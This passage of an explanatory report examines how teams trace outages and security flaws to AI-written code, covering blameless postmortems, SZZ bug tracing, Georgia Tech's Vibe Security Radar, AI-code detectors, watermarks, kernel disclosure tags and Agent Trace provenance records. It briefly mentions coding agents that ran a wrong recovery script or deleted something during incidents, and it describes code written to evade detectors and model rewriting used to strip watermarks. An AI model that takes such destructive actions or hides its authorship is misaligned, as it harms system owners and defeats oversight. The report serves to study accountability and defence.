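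She may also have had very little time. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that the speed of AI tools creates pressure to release code faster than people can carefully review it, until review becomes a formality. Dekker would want the report to include that pressure as a working condition, and it is hard to describe the pressure accurately without saying how the team produced so much code.

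The comparison with a programming language is imperfect because many teams expect engineers to check what a coding agent writes, while nobody expects them to check the machine code a compiler produces. Naming the agent in a postmortem therefore raises the question of whether the engineer checked its code. A facilitator can make that question easier to answer by asking everyone, whether or not they used AI, how much code they had to read and how long they had.

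Postmortems can also err by blaming only the AI. Kalache warned that engineers were starting to blame outages on "the AI", which weakens accountability. A review that concludes only that the model made a mistake applies the bad apple theory to a machine. Nakrani, who writes about managing AI-generated work, suggests asking why the system let AI output that nobody owned reach production. This question covers the AI's part and helps the company find something it can change.

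### Other reasons for silence

Blamelessness is a poor explanation for silence about AI at Amazon. Staff reportedly mentioned AI in the first draft of the briefing note and in an internal review, while the public denial came from the company.

Companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they put in writing. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit in which the families of deceased patients alleged that the insurer UnitedHealth kept using an AI tool to deny claims although it knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time. In a case like this, an internal document recording the tool's known weaknesses could help the people suing. The lawsuit isn't about programming, but a software company's lawyers could worry about a postmortem for the same reason.

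Public relations can affect the published postmortem even when the internal one is complete. GitLab's staff write a separate public review when the internal one contains private customer data, sensitive security details or internal-only context. GitLab says the public version should be a shorter review, "not a vaguer one", but a company that wanted to keep quiet about AI could easily treat its choice of tools as internal context.

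Dekker observes that organisations often save face by blaming an accident on an individual, which suggests that the system is sound. A company that sells AI tools has an extra reason to do this. When Amazon attributed the Kiro interruption to "user error", it was protecting its product by blaming a person, which blameless reviews are meant to avoid.

Employers who require their staff to use AI have a similar interest. eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that Amazon set an 80% target for AI use and had dashboards showing whether engineers met daily minimums. An engineer there might hesitate to name a tool in a postmortem because doing so would look like criticism of the policy. But the policy also gives her an excuse, since she was doing what the company had asked. Amazon has since dropped an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by how much text they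 exchanged with AI models, according to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*. Commercial interest also doesn't always stop a company from disclosing AI's part in a failure, as sketch.dev's public admission shows.

An investigator could often separate these motives by comparing the internal postmortem with the public one. If only the internal version names an AI tool, somebody removed the mention for publication, probably for legal or commercial reasons. If neither version mentions AI, the engineers may have been afraid to bring it up, nobody may have asked them, or no AI may have been involved. The investigator can find out which only by asking the people who made the change or checking the records they kept.

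### What recent templates ask about AI

Some recent postmortem guidance does cover AI, mostly for incidents in which a model was part of the running system. TianPan.co's *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* (2026) describes an outage in which an agent misread why a queue of tasks had stopped moving and ran the wrong recovery script. The person writing the postmortem listed the runbook, the written instructions for such problems, as the root cause, although nothing was wrong with it. The team planned to tighten the runbook's wording, which would not have stopped the agent from making the same mistake.

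TianPan.co blames the template, which engineers designed for failures of ordinary code and settings. It recommends four new fields: what the agent concluded, what it should have concluded, what information it missed, and what change to its information or tools would have led it to the right answer. An earlier post on the same site, *Your SRE Postmortem Template Is Missing Six Fields* (2026), covers products that run on language models. It recommends that reviewers record details such as the prompt version and the model that handled the request.

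The *Postmortem Template for Agent Systems* from agent-axiom has lines for the agent or workflow that took part and the input that started it. Cribl's *AI incidents are decision failures. Your postmortem should reflect that* recommends extending existing postmortems instead of replacing them, and notes that a reviewer may have accepted a confident answer without seeing the evidence behind it.

These additions suit a case like Kiro's better than one involving AI-written code. When an agent has just deleted something, its decision is part of the timeline and a reviewer can hardly miss it. But if the failure comes from a faulty line that a model wrote months earlier, the reviewer can explain it as an ordinary bug and complete a standard template without mentioning AI. *How to Write an Incident Postmortem* (Galstian, 2026), a guide from a company that sells an AI coding tool, lists seven standard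 fields, none specifically about AI. An engineer could mention a coding tool under "contributing factors", but only if she thought to do so.

In *Vibe check your vibe code*, the security company Palo Alto Networks advises teams to ask before code goes live whether, if it fails, they could trace "who—or what—decided it was ready". A team that wrote down the answer could consult it when an incident occurred.

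### A specimen set of questions

The questions below are examples of what a team could ask in a blameless review after a faulty code change. They don't come from any company's template.

1. Did an AI tool take part in the change? If so, did it write code, give advice or act directly, and what is the evidence?
2. Which tool and which version of the model did the engineer use?
3. What did the engineer ask for, and which files and documents could the tool read?
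4. Which of the faulty lines came from the tool, which did a person write or edit, and which are uncertain?
5. What did the engineer expect the tool to get right, and what did she check herself?
6. How many lines did the reviewer have to read, how long did that take, and was there a deadline?
7. Did the reviewer know that a tool had written code, and could he see the request?
8. Who or what wrote the tests, and how did they know what the code should do?
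9. How would the team have made the change without the tool, or would it have left the code alone?
10. Which other safeguards could have stopped the fault?

Ruth, a programmer in the invented payment case, might answer that she asked the second model to simplify the file without changing what it did, and expected it to preserve her rule about zero. She ran the existing tests, but none covered a missing setting. Omar, the other programmer, might answer that he had half an hour to read 400 changed lines and didn't know that a model had produced them.

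Their answers suggest two repairs. The payment program should refuse to start without its settings file, which would have prevented the crash regardless of who wrote the code. Whenever a model refactors a file, the team should also run the old and new versions on the same inputs, including missing ones, and compare the results. The team might not have thought of the second repair if Ruth hadn't mentioned the model. It should ask her the questions soon after the outage, while she still remembers what she asked for and before anyone deletes the saved session.

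## Can investigators recover who or what wrote the faulty code?

By the time someone investigates a faulty line, the engineer may have left the company and her AI tool may have deleted the session. The investigator can then check the repository's history, which sometimes names a tool, or the code itself, which may look like a model wrote it. The history is the better place to start because it can also show which change introduced the fault.

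### Starting from the fix

In 2005 Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published a way to find the bug-introducing commit automatically. Other researchers call it SZZ, after their initials, and most later methods build on it. It works backwards from the repair:

1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, usually from its message or from a link to a bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
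3. Go to the version just before the fix and run git blame on those lines, to see which commit last touched each one.
4. Discard any commit that can't be responsible, such as one made after somebody had already reported the bug.

Whatever remains is the answer, which may be one commit or several.

The sketch.dev bug suits this method. A fix that restored "break" would delete the line containing "continue". Git blame would correctly attribute that line to the commit in which the model moved the block, because that commit added the line to the new file.

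But plain git blame would also name the model's commit if a person had typed "continue" by mistake years earlier and the model had only moved the block without changing it. Git blame has options for following moved lines, but these can fail when the lines change during the move. A team that leaves its refactoring to a coding agent may therefore find that git blame attributes faults that people wrote to the agent.

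### How often the tracing is right

Researchers usually judge SZZ by its precision, the share of the commits it names that really introduced the bug, and its recall, the share of the real bug-introducing commits that it finds. Measuring either requires cases with a known answer. Linux kernel developers have supplied thousands of these since 2013 by adding a "Fixes:" line to repairs to identify the commit at fault.

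*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 of these repairs. All six had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60. The developers' labels aren't perfect either. When the researchers checked 383 labels by hand, 81% clearly pointed to the cause of the bug, and for another 7% the researchers didn't know the kernel well enough to decide.

Some of the errors come from later changes, such as re-indenting, that don't affect what the program does. Newer versions of SZZ try to skip these changes. One ignores comments and formatting, and another detects refactoring, although its detector works only on programs written in Java. A cruder version keeps only the most recent candidate commit. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) found that this version was correct about 70% of the time if it also dropped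 commits made after the bug report, but that every version failed on some of the fixes.

Missing code causes a more serious problem, because SZZ works by tracing the lines that a fix deletes. In the invented payment case, a programmer named Ruth and two AI models together wrote a program that retried payments endlessly when its settings file was missing. If her team repairs it by adding a check that stops the program from starting without the file, the fix deletes nothing and SZZ returns no answer. Researchers call such a fix a ghost commit. Lyu and colleagues found that 17.47% of the kernel repairs were ghost commits.

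The fault may also come from a change to a file that the fix never touches. In one kernel case, a developer changed the unit of a constant shared by several files but forgot to update one of those files. The fix corrected the forgotten file, so tracing its lines leads to older commits that were correct when written. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentSZZ* that, because of such cases and the ghost commits, git blame cannot find nearly a quarter of the kernel's bug-introducing commits.

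Language models have improved the tracing. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, compared methods by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. On a sample of 200 kernel fixes, the original SZZ scored 0.54 and the best method of 2025 scored 0.64. A language-model agent that examined old versions of the code scored 0.77, and a simpler agent scored 0.81. It reads the fix, picks out short pieces of text that the faulty change probably contained, and searches the earlier commits for them.

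The models might have seen some of these old fixes during training, so Risse and Böhme also tested the first agent on 100 fixes made after its model's training data ended. It scored 0.81, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its results. But when the researchers withheld both the fix's message and its changes, the score dropped to 0.48, below plain SZZ. Such a tool would therefore be much less useful during an outage, before anyone has understood the fault and written a fix.

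AgentSZZ, which Lyu, Shi and their co-workers built, scored 0.75 on the kernel but only 0.56 on a set of bugs from the Apache projects, where a fix more often had several bug-introducing commits. The agent tended to name just one. The payment case also involved two commits, since the crash required both Ruth's rule about zero and a line that a model wrote. A tool that named only one of them would be correct but incomplete, and if it named only the model's commit, a reader would blame AI for the whole outage.

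All these scores describe tools working through hundreds of bugs without help. An engineer investigating one serious outage can check each candidate herself, and she can also search the history with the command git bisect. She supplies a test that fails when the fault is present. Git picks a commit halfway through the history, she runs the test, and the result shows which half to search next. Searching a thousand commits takes about ten runs. Lyu and colleagues left the command out of AgentSZZ because it requires compiling and running old versions, which is a lot of work for thousands of bugs but manageable for one major outage.

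Bisecting doesn't depend on which lines the fix changed, so missing or moved code is less of a problem. In Ruth's case, a test that ran the program without its settings file would start to fail at the second model's refactoring. Bisecting would identify that commit, though not Ruth's earlier one. Investigators can usually find the commit that completed the fault, as long as the old versions still run and somebody can reproduce the failure.

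### What a signature in a commit proves

Many teams squash their commits, combining all the work on a change into a single commit when they merge it. If Ruth wrote three commits by hand and a model wrote two, the main history may show only one commit under her name. Git blame can then lead to the right commit without separating her lines from the model's. Squashing may also remove trailers. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) says that whether they survive depends on how the merge composes the new message. If the original branch still exists, the investigator should check it before drawing any conclusion from a missing trailer.

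A surviving trailer is evidence of who or what wrote the code, but not proof, because Git does not check it and anyone can type any name. Even an accurate trailer can mislead, as one apparently did in the rsync dispute.

Segal and his co-authors looked for signs of coding agents in the commits that GitHub's security advisories cite, which are mostly fixes. Their software matched 498 advisories, but two of the authors checked the matches by hand and rejected 29. In those cases, the software had misidentified two human programmers named Devin as the coding agent Devin because their name appeared in the commit trailers. One of the programmers accounted for 28 of the 29 errors.

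Segal and colleagues also separated signs that an agent took part in a commit from signs that a project merely uses one. A CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for Anthropic's agent, shows that somebody prepared the project for the tool, but not that the tool wrote any particular line. For 448 of the 469 advisories left after the check, the commit included a direct statement that an AI tool had taken part. In 31 of those, the statement used only a general phrase such as "AI-assisted" and didn't name a tool. The researchers call even the direct statements declarations, not verified authorship.

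A missing AI signature is weaker evidence than a present one. A person may have written the code by hand, the tool may never sign its commits, a squash may have dropped the trailer, or a programmer may have deleted it. If a team's only AI tool signs every commit by default and nobody turns the setting off, an unsigned commit is fairly good evidence that a person wrote it. For most public repositories, though, outsiders don't know which AI tools the team uses or how they are configured.

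### The Vibe Security Radar

Researchers at Georgia Tech have combined tracing and the search for signatures on a large scale. In May 2025 they started the Vibe Security Radar to find published security flaws that AI coding tools introduced. The name refers to vibe coding, the practice of describing a program to a model and accepting the result with little or no reading. Security flaws suit this work because public databases list them, often with a link to the repair, while most outages have no such public record.

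Vibe Security Radar works in six stages, according to its own account of its method. The software loads security advisories in bulk from public databases and collects their links to repairs. If an advisory has no link, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the flaw. It then traces the repair back with git blame, as SZZ does, but only through files that a language model has judged relevant to the flaw. It checks each commit it finds for the signatures of 40 AI tools, such as trailers and bots' email addresses, and ignores bots that do routine work without a language model.

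In the last stage, the project uses a language model to identify the flaw from the repair, then to check whether each signed commit introduced it. This removes commits that only touched the same file. The project acknowledges that the tracing can still pick the wrong commit and that its model may misclassify borderline cases. Its description includes no step for distinguishing a person from a tool of the same name, a confusion that Segal and colleagues had to correct by hand.

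By the end of March 2026 the team had confirmed 74 cases. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* places about 18 of them in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, and rates 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* divides the 2026 cases into six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March.

The project's public page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, gives a slightly higher total of 78, with coverage up to 24 March. That figure appears not to have changed for months, because Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian article written after mid-July, still reported it as current.

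Several things could have produced the rise from six to 35 in two months. Programmers may have used more AI, or more of them may have used tools that sign their work. The number of published flaws was also growing quickly. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub in 2026 up to late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three years before. The radar's monthly counts can't separate these causes.

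### How many cases the radar misses

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. His main example is OpenClaw, an open-source project that he says relies heavily on vibe coding. OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories at the time, but its developers had stripped out most traces of AI tools, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

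If AI introduced all of OpenClaw's 300 flaws, the radar found one in 15. If it introduced half of them, the radar found about one in seven or eight. The team's multiplier is therefore plausible for a project like OpenClaw. Applying it to all open-source software assumes that other projects hide their AI use to a similar degree, which nobody has measured. The radar might miss very little in a project whose programmers always keep the trailers, but it would miss everything in one whose programmers accept suggestions from a tool that never adds them. The estimate is an informed guess based on a few projects the researchers know well.

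The radar also can't examine most of the flaws it loads. According to its page, only 24% of the 46,831 advisories have a fix, so tracing can begin in about 11,000 cases. AI may also have written some of the flaws in the remaining advisories and in closed-source programs.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said that the 74 cases are a lower bound, not a ratio. He warned against dividing 74 by the roughly 50,000 advisories and concluding that AI causes hardly any flaws, because the team hasn't shown that people wrote the code behind the others. He is right about the ratio, but the 74 are a strict lower bound only if all of them are correct, and the limitations the team lists mean that some could be wrong. Still, it would take a great many false matches to outnumber the cases that the method can't detect.

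### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in more of the radar's cases than any other tool. Zhao says this is mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while the suggestions GitHub Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace. Claude Code's wide use probably contributes too.

A hypothetical example shows how much uneven signing can distort comparisons between tools. Two tools each write the faulty code behind 100 published flaws, but the first signs 90% of its commits and the second signs 5%. A tracker that relies on signatures finds 90 flaws from the first tool and five from the second, so the first looks 18 times worse when the two are equally bad. If the first tool's maker then halves its flaws, the tracker finds 45, and the tool still looks nine times worse than the second even though it now causes half as many flaws.

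In their study of repairs, Segal and colleagues found Claude named in 68% of the advisories with a direct AI signature, far ahead of Copilot and Cursor. The commits in those advisories mostly repaired flaws. Claude leads both this list and the list of faults, so its place on the list of faults isn't good evidence that it writes worse code than its rivals. Segal and colleagues warn against reading their counts as market share, because tools differ in how consistently they leave a signature.

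A company whose tool signs its work supplies the evidence that others use against it. This gives the company an incentive to turn the signatures off, which would immediately improve its apparent record. A programmer who worries that colleagues will think less of her has a similar reason to delete the signature. Records that a team's systems create automatically as code is written would depend less on such choices.

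### Reading the style of the code

When AI-written code has no signature, Zhao hopes to recognise it from the code alone. He says models name variables, structure functions and handle errors in characteristic ways, and his team is training software to detect these patterns.

The idea of detecting AI-written code comes from detectors for ordinary prose. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) recounts that early detectors used statistics such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Text written by a model tends to have lower perplexity. Later detectors use a classifier trained on embeddings of passages written by people and models. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a passage's form and meaning. In principle, both approaches also work on code, where the features can include spacing and names.

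Authorship is in some ways harder to identify in code than in prose, because a programming language dictates much of what a programmer types and many teams run formatting software that erases personal habits of spacing. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors designed for prose on code and found that they had serious trouble, which it attributes to differences in grammar and meaning between code and prose.

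Detectors trained on code do better, at least in some tests. *Droid* (2025) tested two of its own detectors on 15,000 pieces of Python code that Meta's Llama 3.3 had rewritten. They identified 98.95% and 99.11% as machine-made, although their training data very probably contained none of this material. These figures measure only recall, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. *Droid* therefore also tested the detectors on human-written code that models were unlikely to have seen in training, and concludes that the detectors work well on new data.

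*AICD Bench* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that most published accuracy figures come from tests whose examples closely resemble the training data. Its own test includes unfamiliar models, programming languages and kinds of software, as well as code written to escape detection. Existing detectors did poorly on such material.

Both results can be true, since *Droid* reports success with one unfamiliar model in one popular language, while *AICD Bench* covers a wider range. An investigator is likely to face the harder conditions. Companies replace their models every few months, so the model that wrote a faulty line may be newer than the detector. The code may also belong to a specialised system unlike anything in the detector's training data.

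Detection is harder still when a person and a model both contributed to the code. In *Droid*'s Python test, a model rewrote existing code in full, but in ordinary work a person often edits a model's draft, or a model changes a few lines in a file that a person wrote. A detector run on the whole of Ruth's payment file might correctly classify its style as human, and an investigator could then wrongly conclude that a person wrote the line that turned a missing number into zero. That line alone gives a detector very little style to analyze. The sketch.dev fault was a single word, "continue", which looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

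### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the company running a model plants in the code as the model writes it, so it doesn't depend on the model's natural habits. Somebody who knows the secret can look for the pattern later.

One common kind of watermark is a pattern in the choice of tokens, the words and symbols that a model produces one at a time. Several tokens are often acceptable at a given point. The system uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then nudges the model towards one half, the "green" one. In unmarked code, about 50% of the tokens will be green by chance. If the nudge raises this to 75%, a marked program of 200 tokens will have about 150 green ones instead of about 100. Chance alone almost never produces 150, so that count is overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

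The same watermark is nearly useless on a short fragment. A marked line of eight tokens has six green ones on average, but about one in seven unmarked lines of that length also has six or more. Detection is often harder in practice, because the rules of the programming language may allow only one token, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Investigators usually want to trace the few lines that failed, and a fragment that short provides the least evidence.

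Editing also weakens the pattern. Because the preceding tokens help determine which half is green, renaming a variable changes the division for the tokens that follow it, and the count of green tokens moves back towards the level expected by chance. *SynMark* (2026) reduces this problem by tying the pattern to the meaning of the code so far instead of to the nearby tokens. It hides an eight-bit message, enough to distinguish 256 sources, and recovered more of that message than competing methods after renaming and other random changes. *SynMark* reports that such changes still have some effect.

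*CLASP* (2025) encodes the message in the choice between equivalent ways of writing the same code. Its test renamed up to all of a program's variables, applied up to three random transformations, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the code to remove the watermark. *CLASP* reports that the watermark remained highly recoverable after the rewriting. *RoCoMark* (2026), however, argues that rewriting by a real language model defeats many watermarks, because designers train them against simple, artificial edits that differ too much from such rewriting.

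Software teams rewrite code as part of normal maintenance, but these papers treat rewriting as an attack by somebody who wants to hide the code's origin. Ruth wasn't trying to hide anything when she asked a second model to simplify her payment file, yet the rewrite could have damaged the first model's watermark as much as a deliberate attack. A latent defect may go through several such rewrites before it causes an outage.

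Watermarks also help only if the company behind the model added them before anything went wrong, and the company must then share the secret used to detect them or check the code itself. If an investigator finds no watermark, either a person or a model that doesn't use watermarks may have written the code. A clear watermark in a long stretch of code would be strong evidence that a model produced it, but wouldn't show which lines a person later changed, though the commit history might.

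### What a detector's flag is worth

Even a good detector can mislead an investigator who ignores how common AI-written code is in the code she is examining. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written code and wrongly flags 10% of human-written code. If it checks 1,000 pieces of code and 30% are AI-written, it correctly flags 270 of those 300 and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 that people wrote. So 270 of its 340 flags, or about 79%, are right.

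If only 5% are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 45 of those 50 but wrongly flags 95 of the 950 written by people. Only 45 of its 140 flags are then right, or about 32%, even though the detector is as good as before. The table adds a team that uses AI for most of its code.

| Share of code that is AI-written | Flags per 1,000 pieces | Flags that are right | AI-written share of unflagged code |
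|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 340 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 740 | 97% | 31% |

In the last row, a flag is very reliable, but it adds less than it seems to, because an investigator who knew the team's habits would already have put the chance that the code was AI-written at 80%. Nearly a third of the code that the detector does not flag is also AI-written.

This detector flags AI-written code nine times as often as human code, so a flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the code by nine. If the investigator starts with odds of 3 to 7 (a 30% chance), a flag raises them to 27 to 7. Starting odds of 1 to 19 rise only to 9 to 19. Other evidence can change the starting odds. A receipt showing that the engineer subscribed to an AI coding tool that month would raise them, as would a colleague's memory of seeing the engineer use it.

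A detector can be much more useful for estimating how much of a large collection of code is AI-written than for identifying which pieces are. Suppose it flags 90% of AI-written pieces and 10% of human-written ones. If the AI-written share is *p*, the detector flags 0.9*p* of the collection correctly and 0.1(1 − *p*) wrongly, for a total of 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If it flags 34% of the pieces, a researcher can subtract 0.1 and divide by 0.8 to get the correct share, 30%. Of the 340 flags per 1,000 pieces, 70 are wrong, but the researcher doesn't need to know which ones.

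The correction works only if the error rates are right for that collection. Suppose the code is in an unfamiliar language and the detector wrongly flags 15% of human code instead of the assumed 10%. If 5% of the collection is AI-written, the detector will flag nearly 19% of it, and the researcher will calculate a share of about 11%, more than twice the true share. The poor results that *AICD Bench* found on unfamiliar code therefore also matter for estimates of totals. But a researcher can have people label a sample from the collection, use it to measure the error rates again and correct the estimate.

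That remedy is harder to apply to a single case, because the average error rate may not hold for the person involved. The detector may consistently mistake a programmer's code for AI-written code if she writes long, tidy comments and explicit variable names. Running it on ten of her commits wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake on each one. In the example with 30% AI-written code, a false-alarm rate of 40% for her would cut the chance that a flag is right from 79% to 49%.

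The investigator may be able to measure how often the detector wrongly flags an engineer's own code, because many engineers have commits from before they used AI tools. If the detector flags 2% of an engineer's old commits, catches 90% of AI-written code, and AI wrote about 30% of her recent commits, a flag on the faulty commit means about a 95% chance that AI wrote it. That would be a good reason to ask her about the commit and to look for a surviving record of an AI session. But the figure would apply to the commit as a whole, and the fault might be a single line that she added by hand.

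## How would provenance records work, and where would they fail?

A person or program creates a provenance record at the time of an edit, when the origin of the code is known. An investigator could therefore use it to identify who or what wrote a line, whereas a detector gives only a probability and a leftover signature may mislead. Existing designs range from a few words in a commit message to a signed copy of the whole conversation between a programmer and a model.

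### The Linux kernel's trailer

The simplest record is a commit trailer. The Linux kernel developers made such a trailer official policy for part of 2026. Gilbert (2025) had suggested the idea in a patch titled *(AI?) Tool disclosure tag*. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that the project had long accepted automatically generated code and tests without asking for disclosure. Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, then promised to write a policy but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

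The Linux kernel project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to any patch that AI had helped with. At first the line had to name the tool and the model version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing both with "LLM", because the names advertised proprietary products and gave reviewers almost no information. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated Brauner's patch under the title *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them. By September, *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, required the short form.

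The rule lasted about another month. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 senior developers agreed to drop it at their annual meeting on 8 October. Of 18,533 changes prepared for Linux 7.3, only 1,884, or about 10%, had the tag. Dave Airlie, a maintainer at the meeting, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models.

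By November the instruction had disappeared from the Linux kernel documentation. AI agents still may not add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a person certifies her right to submit the code. That person takes full responsibility for the contribution. Disclosure has not ended altogether. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* notes that removing the instruction would not affect the kernel's separate guidance on generated content. A participant in the July debate about removing the tag pointed out that this guidance includes a request for contributors to disclose their tools. Participants in the October meeting suggested doing so in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. A reviewer will see it there, but git blame won't lead an investigator to it, so she would have to find the email in the mailing list's archive.

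Because so few changes had tags, a missing tag was weak evidence that AI had not helped. Suppose AI helped with half of the kernel's changes and every tag was accurate. Out of 100 changes, ten would have a tag, and AI would have helped with 40 of the other 90. A missing tag would lower the chance of AI assistance only from 50% to 44%.

The presence of a tag is better evidence than its absence, but "LLM" doesn't show what the model did. Ryabitsev had been experimenting with adding a list of uses in brackets, such as "design, codegen, tests". That list would help an investigator more than the model's name, since "codegen" means the model generated code, while "tests" alone suggests it didn't write the part that failed. Such a list might have prevented the argument over rsync, where readers took Claude's trailer to mean Claude had written the change.

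### Line-by-line notes

A trailer covers a whole commit, while Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, tracks individual lines. It relies on coding agents to report their own edits. Before and after each edit, a hook (a small program that runs automatically at set moments) saves a checkpoint, which is a small diff that Git AI labels as AI-generated or human. When the programmer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a log that links ranges of lines to the agent's session. It attaches the log as a Git note, which is text stored beside a commit without altering it.

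An engineer can then run Git AI's version of git blame and see an agent's name beside the lines it wrote. Transcripts of the programmer's conversations with the agent stay outside the repository, on the programmer's computer or in a store her team shares. The engineer can also ask an agent that has read the transcript why the code is written as it is. An investigator should still read the transcript herself, because the agent's answer is a new interpretation of the conversation and could be wrong.

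The project calls detecting AI-written code an "anti-pattern", on the grounds that agents can report exactly which lines they wrote. This argument is sound where the hooks were running.

### Agent Trace

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Agent Trace* in January 2026 as a proposed common format for provenance records, so that one company's tools could read records written by another's. It is a specification, not a program, and it leaves open where the records should be stored.

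A record starts with the version of the format, an identifier, a time and a list of files. Under each file it lists the conversations that contributed to it, and under each conversation the ranges of lines that came out of it. It can also contain the commit, the name of the tool, the name of the model and a link to the stored conversation. Every range can have a contributor of one of four types:

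- **Human:** a person wrote the code directly.
- **AI:** a model generated it.
- **Mixed:** a person edited a model's output, or a model edited a person's code.
- **Unknown:** nobody can determine the origin.

An "unknown" category is valuable because people otherwise tend to count missing information as human work. A "mixed" category is less helpful after an outage. If a faulty line is in a mixed range, the investigator knows that both a person and a model worked on the range but not which of them introduced the fault.

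A range can also have a content hash, a short string computed from the text of the lines. The same text always gives the same string, so a tool can recognise the lines after somebody moves them. The hash in Cursor's example is a fast kind that doesn't resist deliberate tampering, so it can't prove that nobody has altered the code.

Most of the useful fields are optional. The shortest valid entry in the specification records only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, with no commit, model or conversation. An investigator could not find that entry by looking up a commit.

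In November 2026 the specification was still version 0.1.0, a request for comments, with the same fields as in January. It also still had a small error in its rule for version numbers, which allows only two numbers separated by a dot. A program that enforced the rule would reject Cursor's own example, which has three.

### From a crashing line to a conversation

To see how the lookup should work, suppose that in March, Nadia, a programmer at a parcel company, has a coding agent write a function that calculates the average delivery time for each depot. One line divides the total minutes by the number of deliveries. In November the company opens a depot that has not delivered anything yet. The program divides by zero and crashes, and no driver gets a schedule that morning.

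Nadia's colleague Callum reads the error log, which points to line 212 of the file schedule.py. He then follows the three steps in the specification:

1. He runs git blame on line 212. It shows commit 7c41e9, which Nadia made on 4 March. With an extra option, it also shows that the line was number 58 in that commit.
2. He looks up the trace for commit 7c41e9 and schedule.py.
3. He finds the range that contains line 58.

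The relevant part of the record, in simplified form, is:

```
commit        7c41e9
file          schedule.py
lines         51 to 67
contributor   ai
model         (name and version)
conversation  session 8841
```

The third step requires the original line number, because the ranges refer to the file as it was when the tool made the record. Cursor describes this step as a search for "the range containing line N", but it also uses N for the line in the first step. Since March, Nadia's colleagues have added 154 lines above the division. If Callum searched for its current line number, 212, he would find either nothing or a range that belongs to other code.

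Finally Callum opens session 8841. Nadia had asked for the average for each depot and mentioned that every depot delivers parcels daily. The agent wrote the division without a check for zero. Git blame would have given him only Nadia's name. He now knows that a model wrote the line, and that the assumption behind the crash was in her request.

### Where the lookup breaks

The second step is the most fragile. Programmers often rebase their work before merging it, which means Git replays their commits on top of a newer version of the project and gives each one a new identifier. If Nadia had rebased, git blame would show the new identifier while the trace still contained 7c41e9, and Callum's search would fail. Squashing her commits into one would have the same effect. Cursor leaves both problems to the people who build tools on the format.

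Git AI rewrites its notes whenever the history changes. The extension can do that only where it is running, so a team that squashes commits on its hosting company's website needs the software there too. Another approach is to use Jujutsu, a version-control system that gives each change an identifier and keeps it through a rebase. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026) describes a working setup. Squashing still separates traces from their changes, and when a programmer splits a change in two, the specification doesn't define which half the trace belongs to.

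Plain Git also has a timing problem. A hook that runs after each edit runs before the programmer has committed that edit. As Classmethod explains, Cursor's sample program gets the latest commit from Git. Its record therefore names the commit before the one that git blame will show for the edit.

Later edits can also separate code from its trace. Suppose that in June a colleague runs a formatting program that re-indents line 58. A plain git blame then leads to the formatting commit, which has no trace. The content hash doesn't help, because changing the spacing or renaming a variable anywhere in the 17 lines changes the hash. Classmethod also found that Cursor's sample program doesn't write the hash. In Classmethod's test, the agent's recorded range stayed correct after a person added a function at the end of a file. The range would have been wrong if the person had inserted the new lines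 among the agent's, so Classmethod advises treating the line numbers as a hint.

If Nadia had asked a chatbot in her web browser and pasted in its answer, no agent's hook would have run to record where the code came from. A hook can also miss its own agent's changes. Classmethod's runs when Claude Code uses its tools for writing and editing files, so it would miss a file that the agent changed through a separate script. Cursor's specification counts such code as the agent's and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs, but leaves the comparison to each tool. A hook may also wrongly credit an agent with a function that a person wrote and the agent only moved.

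Provenance records also fail when nobody has installed the recorder. agentdiff, another open-source recorder, captures nothing until a programmer has set it up once on their machine and again in each repository. Its sample output for a file labels every line with either an agent's name or "human". If "human" means only that no agent reported the line, AI-written code would be labeled "human" whenever the hook was switched off.

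A record can also be false by accident. Classmethod's first demonstration script used a fixed model name because the hook didn't receive the real one, so it would have recorded that name no matter which model was running. Classmethod warns its readers about this and explains how to get the real name.

### What a signature adds

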